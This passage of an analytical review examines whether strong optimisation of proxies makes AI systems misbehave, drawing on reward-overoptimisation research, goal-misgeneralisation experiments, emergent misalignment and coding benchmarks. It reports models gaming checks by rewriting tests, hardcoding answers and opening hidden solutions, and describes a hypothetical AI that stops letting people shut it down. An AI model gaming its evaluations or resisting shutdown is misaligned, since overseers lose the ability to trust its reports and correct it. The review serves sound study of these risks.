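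By the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which means four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 4 nats, or roughly the best of 148 answers, the gain would disappear at 16 nats, or the best of about 24 million. Best-of-n selection therefore needs a very large number of samples to erase its own gains. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from where it started, though Gao and colleagues warn against comparing the two methods by KL divergence, because reinforcement learning produces far more of it for the same change in scores.

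The researchers chose the formula for the best-of-n curve from data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then found that it still worked at $n=60{,}000$.

Gao and colleagues think the fall in gold score is mostly extremal. For example, if longer answers were always better among the examples a proxy learned from, it may keep giving higher scores to longer answers far beyond the point where length helps. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the damage, but a larger answering model didn't increase it. A model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. This is evidence against the idea that more capable systems always do more damage when optimising a given proxy, though the experiment tried only two sizes. Gao and colleagues also considered their models too weak to manipulate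 a proxy deliberately, and cautioned that the formulas might fail for models that could.

### Later measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for the curve in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on human preferences, with no separate proxy model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats reward hacking as a structural weakness of training on proxies.

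Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much selection a given amount of data can support. Their theory limits the average gain in true quality to

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread in quality among answers, $K$ the KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $p$ the share of answers that are relevant to a given request. Once $K$ passes the second term, more selection can't raise the limit, and only more data can. But doubling the limit requires a logarithm four times as large. A developer with 1,000 relevant comparisons would need roughly eight trillion.

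The experiments are more persuasive than the proof, because the proof treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, which isn't true of real answers. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and selected the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score that selection reached grew almost exactly as the square root of $\ln M$, although a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy.

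Other work has tried to avoid the fall. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) notes that most methods for searching through a model's answers assume that the score is exactly right. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a softer version of best-of-n that lets developers choose how strongly to favour the highest score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism, which means marking down options whose scores are doubtful. As the number of samples grew on a set of school mathematics problems, ordinary best-of-n selection first improved accuracy and then reduced it, while the pessimistic version kept improving. So the fall isn't inevitable, at least on problems of that kind.

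Real proxies can also fail in less dramatic ways. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose reward depended on surface features of its answers. Training raised the model's score on 84 held-out cases without making its answers more correct. The model had learned to write longer answers with more citations and jargon, and never to commit to a conclusion. The paper proves that this is the best strategy whenever a reward of that kind has no penalty for abstaining.

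Deliberate manipulation, which Gao and colleagues left out, may require a model to understand what its evaluator will accept. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found visible cheating on coding tasks only in models that had also developed a measurable grasp of this, and both appeared only above a certain model size. If this holds more widely, the reassuring result about larger models may not apply to current systems.

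### When the proxy leaves something out

A proxy can do harm by omitting things people value, even if it perfectly measures everything it includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several features that people value and too few resources to provide unlimited amounts of them all. People give a robot an objective that includes only some of these features. The paper's first theorem states that if the robot's optimisation settles into a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value.

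In the robot's final state, every feature omitted from its objective must be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by reducing that feature a little and spending the freed resources on something its objective includes, so the state would not be final.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about the sum of four amounts, which are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. None of them can fall below zero, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose it starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of variety and well-being, for a total of 16. As it shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four amounts are 5. If it continues, the total falls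 to 14.1, with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and no variety or well-being. This is the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, but here it happens without any measurement error.

A total of 14.1 is worse than the start but not ruinous. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which people can end up arbitrarily badly off. At least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough, and moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. The second condition typically holds because of diminishing returns.

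The theorems also assume that the robot eventually gets the best possible score and that nobody changes its objective. A planner that stops at a good enough score may never get close to the minimum. But the assumption about resources is weaker than it looks, because the robot will sacrifice a feature its objective leaves out for even a tiny gain. The theorem therefore fits the completely indifferent AI Soares had in mind, but not one that cares slightly.

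### When errors are rare but enormous

Sometimes strong selection brings high scores and no real gain. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is true value and $X$ is error, and show that a lot depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The error is *heavy-tailed* if its chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

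$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,P(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } t>0$$

Suppose true value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$ for any $x$ above 1. Among 1,000 plans, the largest error is typically about 11, while the best plan has a true value of about 3.2. Among a million plans, the largest error is about 113 and the best true value about 4.9. The winner is then almost certainly a plan with an enormous error, and its true value is close to average. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and value are independent, and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier, then

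$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V\mid X+V\ge t]=\mathbb{E}[V]$$

Requiring ever higher scores can eventually select a plan no better than one picked at random. But if large errors become rare fast enough and value has no upper limit, the selected plan's expected value grows without limit as the required score rises, so strict selection works.

Developers commonly penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, but this may not help when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the errors are the same as above, and a model behaves as before 99% of the time but otherwise gives an answer whose error exceeds 1,000. Its average score rises by about 15, at a divergence of about 0.15 nats. If it instead gives an answer whose error exceeds a million once in 100,000 times, the score again rises by about 15, but the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. The penalty is then almost zero, and the real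 quality of the model's answers barely changes.

Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models and found scores that looked light-tailed. For one of them, a search for texts with unusually high scores turned up nothing that would be worth its cost in divergence. This leaves a puzzle, since light-tailed, independent errors should have prevented the fall that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors weren't independent of true value. For instance, if a proxy is accurate about very good and very bad answers but makes big errors about mediocre ones, the highest scores will go to mediocre answers. (They also allow that OpenAI's proxies may simply have had heavier tails.)

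El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the error distribution determines the outcome. They distinguish a weak law, under which too much optimisation is useless, from a strong law, under which it does harm, and Bensinger's argument depends on the strong law.

### Why harder goals make it worse

A test that only passes or fails a plan can't give an enormous score, so heavy tails don't arise in the same way. But its approvals still become less reliable as the goal gets harder. Suppose a test approves every plan that would work and wrongly approves one in every million bad plans. If one plan in 1,000 works, 99.9% of the plans it approves are good. If only one plan in a billion works, the same test, with the same error rates, approves about a thousand bad plans for every good one.

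A plan that fails may do no harm, as when an emulation doesn't run, but mistaking a dangerous plan for a safe one is more serious. Turner's planner picks the most promising of the safe plans, and he assumes that its safety constraint is correct. Suppose the filter approves every safe plan but also wrongly approves one dangerous plan in a million. If a tenth of the successful plans are safe, only about one approved plan in 110,000 is dangerous. If just one successful plan in ten million is safe, dangerous plans outnumber safe ones by about ten to one even after filtering. The share of successful plans that are dangerous therefore matters much more when the filter makes mistakes than when it is perfect.

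*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) offers a more formal version of the worry. In its model, a designer conveys a limited number of bits about what people want, and an AI that knows its environment well maximises the resulting proxy. The proxy depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them. The paper considers cases where almost every possible outcome is much worse than the present. Random behaviour is safe in these cases because reaching one of those outcomes takes skill. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective would rearrange the world.

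They prove that, under such conditions, a capable enough AI produces a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information. This fits Bensinger's claim that competence is the source of the danger. It also suggests a remedy he doesn't emphasise, which is to limit the AI's capabilities by the right amount, so that it is both safe and valuable. But the proof requires a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes, and training a model to imitate people doesn't use such an objective.

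Small errors in an AI's values may not always be fatal. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith sets out the argument that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values produces a worthless future, because those values resemble the right ones only in familiar cases. He says the argument isn't airtight, and that someone would have to explain when and why the resemblance breaks down. He also asks why it wouldn't apply to people, whose values differ from one another too. If small differences were always fatal, almost anyone's ideal future would be worthless to almost everyone else, and Carlsmith expects that a great many people's ideal futures would be much better than that.

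### Proxies that hold up

Some proxies remain reliable under strong optimisation. A proof checker such as Lean will accept an invalid mathematical proof only if the checker has a bug, no matter how many proofs a planner searches through. There is no equally reliable way to judge whether a plan would be good for people. Reward models are much less reliable, but Gao and colleagues found that these models improved with size and more data.

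Developers can also correct a proxy as they go. Gao and colleagues work out what would happen if developers collected fresh human judgements and trained a new proxy at each of $k$ equal stages. If their constants stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

Replacing the proxy even once would leave the score above zero at the point where an unchanging proxy would have brought it back to zero. This is expected to stop working when the stages become too short.

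In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people can keep gaining if they regularly update the objective to mention what they currently care about most, provided the robot wastes nothing, doesn't change the world faster than they can respond, and leaves them able to make the updates. According to premise 2 of Bensinger's argument, most successful plans would not meet that last condition, because people who can change the objective can also interfere with the plan. Regular updates are therefore a good way to correct a proxy that goes wrong gradually, but not to correct an AI that can already prevent them.

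Finally, a bad result by these measures can fall far short of a disaster. When Gao and colleagues' curve falls below zero, the model is writing worse answers than it did before training. Kwa and colleagues call a result catastrophic when the model is no better than the one the developers started with. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most of the reward hacking reported so far has been benign. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that the existing papers on Goodhart's law don't address which models could be informative about extinction. A text model optimised for a bad proxy wastes its readers' time. To kill people, a plan would also have to control something their lives depend on and keep optimising after they had noticed the harm.

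## Why skills may carry over to new situations when intended goals do not

Even an error-free reward could leave a system with the wrong goal. Training depends only on how a system behaves in the training situations, and systems with different goals can behave identically there. If the situation changes, one of them may keep all its skills but use them for something its trainers never intended. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it in any AI powerful enough to be dangerous, because they think skills carry over to new situations more reliably than goals do.

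### Why experience corrects beliefs but not goals

The argument is point 21 of Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" (2022), which Byrnes quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, his review of the debate about it. Suppose an AI has learned laboratory work at sea level, where water boils at 100°C. If it plans an experiment at 3,000 metres, it will predict the wrong boiling point, because water boils there at about 90°C. A thermometer reveals the mistake, and an AI that compares its predictions with the results can correct it without help.

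Suppose that during training the supervisors approved all the safe experiments and no others. The AI may have learned to aim for safety or to aim for approval, and nothing in its training record could show which. At the new laboratory, the supervisor is easy to mislead, so an AI aiming for approval would choose different experiments from one aiming for safety. If the AI aims for approval and gets it, none of its predictions fail, and it observes nothing that counts against its goal.

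Yudkowsky argues that questions about what the world is like, or what effects actions have, have roughly one right answer, and that almost any training pushes a system toward it. He says goals have no single right answer, because a great many are internally consistent and also fit the training examples.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, give a formal definition of the failure. Let $R$ be the intended reward, $R'$ a different one, $\mathcal{E}$ the training environments and $\mathcal{E}'$ the new ones. Write $\pi$ for the system's policy and $\pi^R$ for a policy that maximises $R$. Then goal misgeneralisation occurs if, for some $R'$,

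$$\pi|_{\mathcal{E}}\approx\pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}}\approx\pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}}\qquad\text{but}\qquad\pi|_{\mathcal{E}'}\approx\pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}'}\not\approx\pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}'}$$

The system's behavior in the training environments is consistent with pursuing either the intended reward or the wrong one, but in the new environments it is consistent only with pursuing the wrong one.

Beliefs can escape correction during training in the same way. If every training experiment took place at sea level, nothing would correct a belief that water always boils at 100°C. So the asymmetry between beliefs and goals appears only if the AI keeps learning in the new situation. It then has a reason to correct its beliefs, since false ones get in the way of almost any goal, but no similar reason to correct its goal. An AI that stopped learning after training might carry both a wrong belief and a wrong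 goal into the new laboratory, which would make it less competent and probably less dangerous.

People can also correct a goal by objecting to what the AI does, but only if they notice the problem and the AI lets them fix it.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) expects some team to build an AI whose skills extend so far beyond its training that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world. He calls this a "sharp left turn", and he expects the AI's good behaviour to break down at the same time. He doesn't assume that the AI rewrites its own code, since humans became far more capable than chimpanzees without doing that.

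Soares expects skills to carry over because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. A system that improves at one of them tends to move toward a general competence that helps with all of them. That competence does not determine what the system uses it for, and Soares sees no equally strong pull toward the goals that people prefer.

He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its AI in video games and simulations. The AI learns to let certain characters remove it from a game, to avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft and to give good answers to moral dilemmas. OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities grow rapidly. It still doesn't convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, because avoiding that error is useful everywhere, but it no longer lets people shut it down.

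The two lessons turn out differently in this account because avoiding shutdown helps with most goals. The sharp left turn argument therefore relies on instrumental convergence, and it is only as convincing as that thesis is for the goals a trained AI would really have. Soares says he is summarising his position "instead of arguing for it". He also admits it is awkward that, on his view, people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. He says good answers to moral questions would not reassure him, but a better technical understanding of intelligence might.

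### Why an unprecedented technology leaves the training conditions

Nobody can train an AI on a million attempts at the first fast whole-brain emulation. Each attempt would cost too much, and after one success the technology would no longer be unprecedented. So the AI has to learn from easier tasks, and its skills have to carry over to the harder one.

Bensinger's argument considers only plans that succeed, and a plan will fail if the planner's skills don't carry over to the new situation. Any planner the argument applies to must therefore have skills that carried over, but success doesn't guarantee that the intended goal did too. This asymmetry matters more for Bensinger than for someone studying AI systems in general, most of which will fail at tasks far outside their training.

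Byrnes adds that an inventive AI changes its own situation. Humans invented ice cream and video games, which were not options for people 100,000 years ago. An AI that invents a new kind of brain scanner will likewise face choices that nobody had in mind when training it.

But some choices stay familiar even when the technology is new. If the AI had learned a rule about other people's property rather than about particular machines, its habit of asking permission could extend to equipment nobody had seen before.

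### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. They trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and obstacles. The coin was always at the far right in the 100,000 computer-generated training levels, but was placed randomly in the test levels. In testing, the network was still good at getting past obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

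Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. That sounds like partial success, but a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it 55.50% of the time, because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it could avoid monsters. In one level, it reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping there with the coin in plain view behind it. (Armstrong and colleagues scored the game differently from Langosco and colleagues, and they were promoting their own company's remedy.)

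Langosco and colleagues also let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. It kept moving right all 114 times it got there, so it had apparently learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

Another of their games is closer to Bensinger's concerns. The agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests brought a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the proportions, half the keys were useless, but the agent had come to treat this resource as a goal and went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest.

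When Langosco and colleagues put the CoinRun coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. Going by Armstrong and colleagues' figure for the crude program, an agent that only moved right would miss the coin in about 45% of those levels, or 0.9% of all its training levels. So a reward difference of less than 1% was enough to make the agent prefer the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere in it.

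Armstrong and colleagues' method let the agent explore the new levels without reward and work out two possible goals. A person could then look at a picture representing each goal and pick the right one. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. The method is proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check, but it suggests that a single answer from a person can help a lot if the question is well chosen.

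These are early results in a very small system, which took about 30 hours to train on one graphics processor. They prove that a system can keep its skills while pursuing the wrong goal, but not that goals are harder to carry over than skills. The researchers had varied the obstacles in 100,000 ways while always keeping the coin in the same place, and once they varied its position, the goal carried over too. Someone defending Yudkowsky could reply that the researchers knew what to vary because they had chosen to hold it fixed, whereas developers of a general AI have no complete list of the features that might matter. This gap in developers' knowledge is a serious difficulty, but learning more would reduce it.

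### Emergent misalignment in language models

A language model might do better than the CoinRun agent because it learns about coins, rewards and people's intentions from human writing before anyone trains it to pursue a goal. But experiments since 2025 have shown that a model's character can change in ways its trainers didn't expect.

Jan Betley and colleagues first discovered this effect in 2025. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that they fine-tuned an aligned model (trained it a little further) on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 they had registered in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented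 the same code as material for a security course. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in a version of the Chinese model Qwen made for coding.

Other researchers have since produced this *emergent misalignment* in many ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists examples that include bad medical advice, cheating on harmless tasks and even a set of aesthetic preferences. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the share of its answers that were misaligned from zero to 40.7%.

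Such percentages are hard to compare because they depend on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the cutoff the researchers choose. A badly trained model may also give harmful answers because it has become less competent. Domingues and colleagues therefore built a test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. They left out items on the training data's subject and measured competence separately. They applied the test to eight models and thirteen training sets, and for twelve of the sets they also trained models on good answers to the same prompts. Those models showed almost no misalignment, so the bad answers caused it, not fine-tuning itself. But models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control, while those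 trained on incorrect advice gave directly harmful recommendations.

As in CoinRun, the training examples fit more than one description. A programmer who writes insecure code without saying so may be careless, or may want to hurt the customer. Nadaf looked for signs that a model already has something like the second character available. He gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the same text with two different instructions, one saying that the speaker was reckless and the other that the speaker was careful, and recorded the difference in the model's internal activity. These differences overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects. Blocking the shared pattern during fine-tuning on bad data cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference.

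This result comes from only one researcher and one model, and the block also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. Nadaf also didn't reproduce the original contrast. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% when the code was labelled educational. So the explanation that the model infers bad intent from the code and adopts it may not hold for every model. Domingues and colleagues say the cause is still disputed, partly because each explanation rests on different models and data.

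In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment spreads broadly but unevenly. They could partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers from the model's internal activity before the fine-tuning. If that works for other models, developers could look for weak points in advance.

Emergent misalignment gives some support to both sides of the argument. A trait that looks like bad character spread from code to politics, so it carried over at least as widely as a skill. This counts against the view that training produces only isolated habits. But fine-tuning on a few thousand examples undid part of the good behaviour that developers had worked hard to instil, which fits Soares's view that such behaviour is shallow. None of the experiments tests the sharp left turn, because the fine-tuning wasn't meant to make the models more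 capable and gave them no new powers.

### Evolution and selective breeding

Soares's main evidence that goals fail to carry over comes from human evolution. Natural selection very consistently favoured apes that left many descendants. The resulting humans could eventually reason about reproduction, but they didn't start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes. Their skills carried over well enough for them to reach the Moon, but they also invented condoms, because the "goal" of having descendants hadn't carried over.

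People don't pursue that goal directly. Byrnes remarks that if they did, they would bid their life savings for the chance to donate sperm. But he also describes a reply from Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, two writers on AI, who point out that humans haven't gone extinct, that most people still have some motivation to have children, and that our descendants may yet spread through space.

Pope objects to the comparison itself. He argues that humans pulled ahead of other animals because they could pass on far more of what they learned. Language models already absorb human knowledge on a large scale, so he sees no reason to expect a second jump of the same kind. Byrnes answers that progress also requires telling good ideas from bad and continuing to build on the good ones. He thinks AI systems will eventually do all of this in every field. The clearest case so far is mathematics, where a program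 such as Lean can check a proof.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training to offer detailed lessons about it. He prefers a fable about a designer named Ev, who plans human drives carefully, tests them in the Africa of 100,000 years ago and then goes away until 2025. She gave people a taste for sugar so that they would eat well, and she returns to find them drinking Coca-Cola. She also gave them hunger, which some of them now take drugs to suppress. The storyteller can decide whether Ev is pleased, but she would certainly be surprised. This lesson is weaker than the one Soares draws, because a surprising outcome need not be terrible.

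Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, because developers shape AI deliberately. If people had bred humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, he would expect those humans to be both across the whole present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might break down only far beyond current human abilities.

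A member of MIRI's staff replied with the example of tigers, in an answer that was his own but that he thought was probably close to MIRI's position. Tigers' prey can't tell orange from green, so natural selection never worked against bright orange fur. Breeders can also produce unwanted traits that they don't monitor, such as pugs' breathing difficulties. Dogs and humans at least start from a familiar design, whereas an AI could vary in ways nobody has thought to check. Another participant pointed out that AI developers, unlike breeders, can specify billions of examples of exactly what they want. Nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English, but training has given language models that ability.

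The breeding comparison seems the better of the two. It implies that the outcome depends on how well people watch for unwanted traits, and it gives little reason for confidence about a system whose abilities go far beyond what its developers could test.

### Whether values carry over too

The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes the opposite claim, that alignment carries over *further* than skills, and Pope argues along similar lines. In Byrnes's summary, their main point is that people usually find it easier to know what they want than how to get it. For example, most people have no idea how to make a deadly new plague, but they already know they are against it. If developers can give an AI preferences at all, those preferences can cover things that nobody can do yet. An AI that was unsure what people wanted could also ask them.

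This is more plausible for language models than it was for the CoinRun agent, which had no concept of what its designers meant. Even misaligned models seem to keep some useful concepts. In the experiment with risky financial advice, the researchers took the pattern of internal activity that corresponded to honesty in the original model and added it to the misaligned one. The share of misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method. So the bad training hadn't erased the original representation of honesty, though strengthening it only partly reversed the misalignment.

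Soares could accept all this, because knowing what people value is different from acting on it. The optimists therefore need evidence that good *behaviour* spreads, which is thinner than the evidence that bad behaviour does. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on bad financial advice and then on good advice. At first, about 40 good examples were enough to make its answers to unrelated questions aligned again, and it stayed aligned even after another round of bad advice. But the good answers in the training set were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

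Training a model on good goals can also lead it to adopt harmful ones in some situations. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) describes a model trained on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in that film. Presumably the training had strengthened the model's tendency to act as the whole character, including the part of his story that the examples left out.

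The experiments support a more modest claim than Yudkowsky's, that a system can keep its skills while pursuing the wrong goal and that its trainers may not expect this. But goals and character traits also sometimes carry over very well, depending on what varied in training and which concepts the system already had. The sharp left turn requires the gap between how well skills and goals carry over to widen as systems become more capable, and no experiment has yet shown this.

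Byrnes traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. Optimists tend to picture people working alongside the AI and telling it what they think of any new options its discoveries create. Pessimists picture an AI that makes one discovery after another by itself, as humanity did while Ev was away. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic because he doubts that people will stay involved at every step. In an emulation project, staying involved would mean stopping after each important discovery until people understood it well enough to have an opinion, while less careful competitors carried on.

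## What tests and incidents show about AI systems given hard tasks

No AI system has yet tried to build a brain emulation, but researchers have given AI systems many smaller tasks and counted how often the systems do things nobody asked for. If Bensinger is right about very hard goals, a milder version of the same pattern should show up in these tests. More of the successful plans should include steps such as cheating, gaining access the system wasn't given or avoiding shutdown as tasks get harder or AI systems get more capable.

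Suppose an AI cheats in a share $q$ of its attempts, cheating works with probability $c$, and an honest attempt works with probability $h$. The share of its successes that involve cheating is then

$$\frac{qc}{qc+(1-q)h}$$

As in the example of the seized computers, this share can rise even if the AI is no more inclined to cheat. If an AI cheats 5% of the time and cheating always works, the share depends on how often honest attempts work. Cheats make up about 5.5% of its successes when honest attempts work 90% of the time, and about 84% when they work only 1% of the time. A stronger version of the prediction is that the AI's tendency to cheat, $q$, also rises, because an AI that can't make honest progress starts looking for ways to cheat.

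Under the formula, the prediction could fail if $c$ falls along with $h$, which may happen because harder tasks may also be harder to cheat on. A more capable AI is probably better at both honest work and cheating, so greater capability alone could move the share in either direction.

Most of the tests concern cheating on computer tasks, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. These labels cover acts that differ greatly in seriousness. For example, Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, uses "reward hacking" for both skipping a verification step and tampering with functions that affect the evaluation.

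### Making a task harder

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. The researchers gave five language models three puzzles, each with five levels of difficulty: the word-guessing game Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi (moving a stack of disks between pegs) and a sliding-tile puzzle. They made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, the Tower of Hanoi by adding disks, and the sliding-tile puzzle by shuffling the tiles more. The models could look through files where the researchers had hidden the solution and exposed a bug in the game's code. A program recorded every time a model opened the solution or exploited the bug.

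For most models and puzzles, the cheating rate rose steadily with difficulty. Roth and colleagues counted cheating in every game, whether or not the model won, so this supports the stronger version of the prediction. The opportunities to cheat stayed the same, but the models used them more often when winning honestly got harder. However, each model played only ten games per puzzle at each level. A model that cheated in three of them could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%. Opening the hidden file also counted as cheating even if the model made no use of it, so a model that looked around more in a hard game would have a higher cheating rate.

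*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) varies difficulty during training instead. Training a model on easier coding problems slowed the spread of reward hacking and made it less common overall. The researchers doubled the training from 400 steps to 800 to check whether the hacking just needed more time to develop, but the rates hardly changed. Less hacking on easier problems is what one would expect if training selects among whatever plans succeed, since honest attempts often succeed on easy problems.

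Other results point the opposite way. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compares cheating on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and the harder LeetCode set. It measures the share of cheats among solutions that passed the visible tests, which is very close to the quantity in the formula. For every model, that share was lower on the LeetCode set. The paper attributes this to harder problems also being harder to cheat on.

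*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports something similar. The researchers added an incorrect test to each problem in an easy and a hard set of programming problems, so that no honest solution could pass. The difficulty of the original problem therefore mattered only because a model still had to pass all the other tests. On average, the easy set was among the most exploited of the study's eight settings.

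So difficulty seems to increase cheating when the shortcut stays equally easy, as it did in the puzzles. It is unclear whether shortcuts would stay equally easy in an emulation project. Stealing computing power might be no harder for a very ambitious project than for a modest one, but faking a working emulation would presumably be much harder than faking a simple program.

### Longer projects

A task can also be hard because it is long. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build 30 pieces of software, ranging from a program that reads a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000 lines). The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then checked the same features in combination, as a real user would need them. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another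 might group rows, while a hidden test would require both at once.

Every model scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues measured reward hacking as the gap between scores on the visible and hidden tests. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. The largest gap was 21 points among projects under 10,000 lines, while some projects over 25,000 lines had gaps of 100 points. The fit is loose ($R^2=0.21$) because some short programs are intricate and some long ones divide easily into parts.

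However, an honest but mediocre programmer could also produce a large gap by building features that work separately but fail together. Some agents clearly cheated, including one that wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But the measure can't separate cheating from ordinary incompetence, so the gap's growth with length is weaker evidence of cheating than it appears. Giving the agents more steps didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. An agent that keeps revising its work to pass visible tests is optimising a proxy, so this result resembles the rise and fall in the reward-model experiments.

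*SWE-Marathon* (2026) suggests two reasons why long tasks might encourage cheating. Attempts to cheat used between 5% and 45% as much text as honest work on the same task, and the agents had hours to look for weaknesses. In 15 of the 20 tasks the researchers audited, at least one run contained an attempt to cheat, and in ten, at least one run contained an actual exploit. These counts show that cheating occurs on very long tasks, but not that it is more common there than on short ones.

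None of the exploits in *SWE-Marathon* earned a reward, because none got past the tests. The share of cheats was therefore zero among rewarded runs, which correspond to the successful plans in the thought experiment. How many successful plans are bad depends partly on who defines success and how carefully they check.

### Tasks with no honest solution

If $h$ is zero, every success is a cheat, and the only question is how often the AI cheats instead of giving up. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates tasks where $h$ is zero by altering the tests in two well-known sets of programming problems. LiveCodeBench contains short, self-contained problems, while SWE-bench contains bugs from real software projects with many files. In one altered problem, the correct answer is 2 but the test requires 3. In others, two tests contradict each other.

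Zhong and colleagues told the models that the written specification mattered more than the tests, that they should not modify any tests, and that they should stop and explain if they found a faulty one. Even so, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests included one wrong answer and 54% of those whose tests contradicted each other. Some models rewrote the tests, and others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

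On LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong answer, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time, far less than on the SWE-bench tasks. The chance of honest success was zero on both, so it can't explain the difference. The SWE-bench tasks were more complicated, but they also gave the models more tools and files to work with, and the experiment doesn't separate these possible causes. *ImpossibleBench* therefore shows how often models cheat when they can't succeed honestly, but not how cheating changes as a task gets gradually harder.

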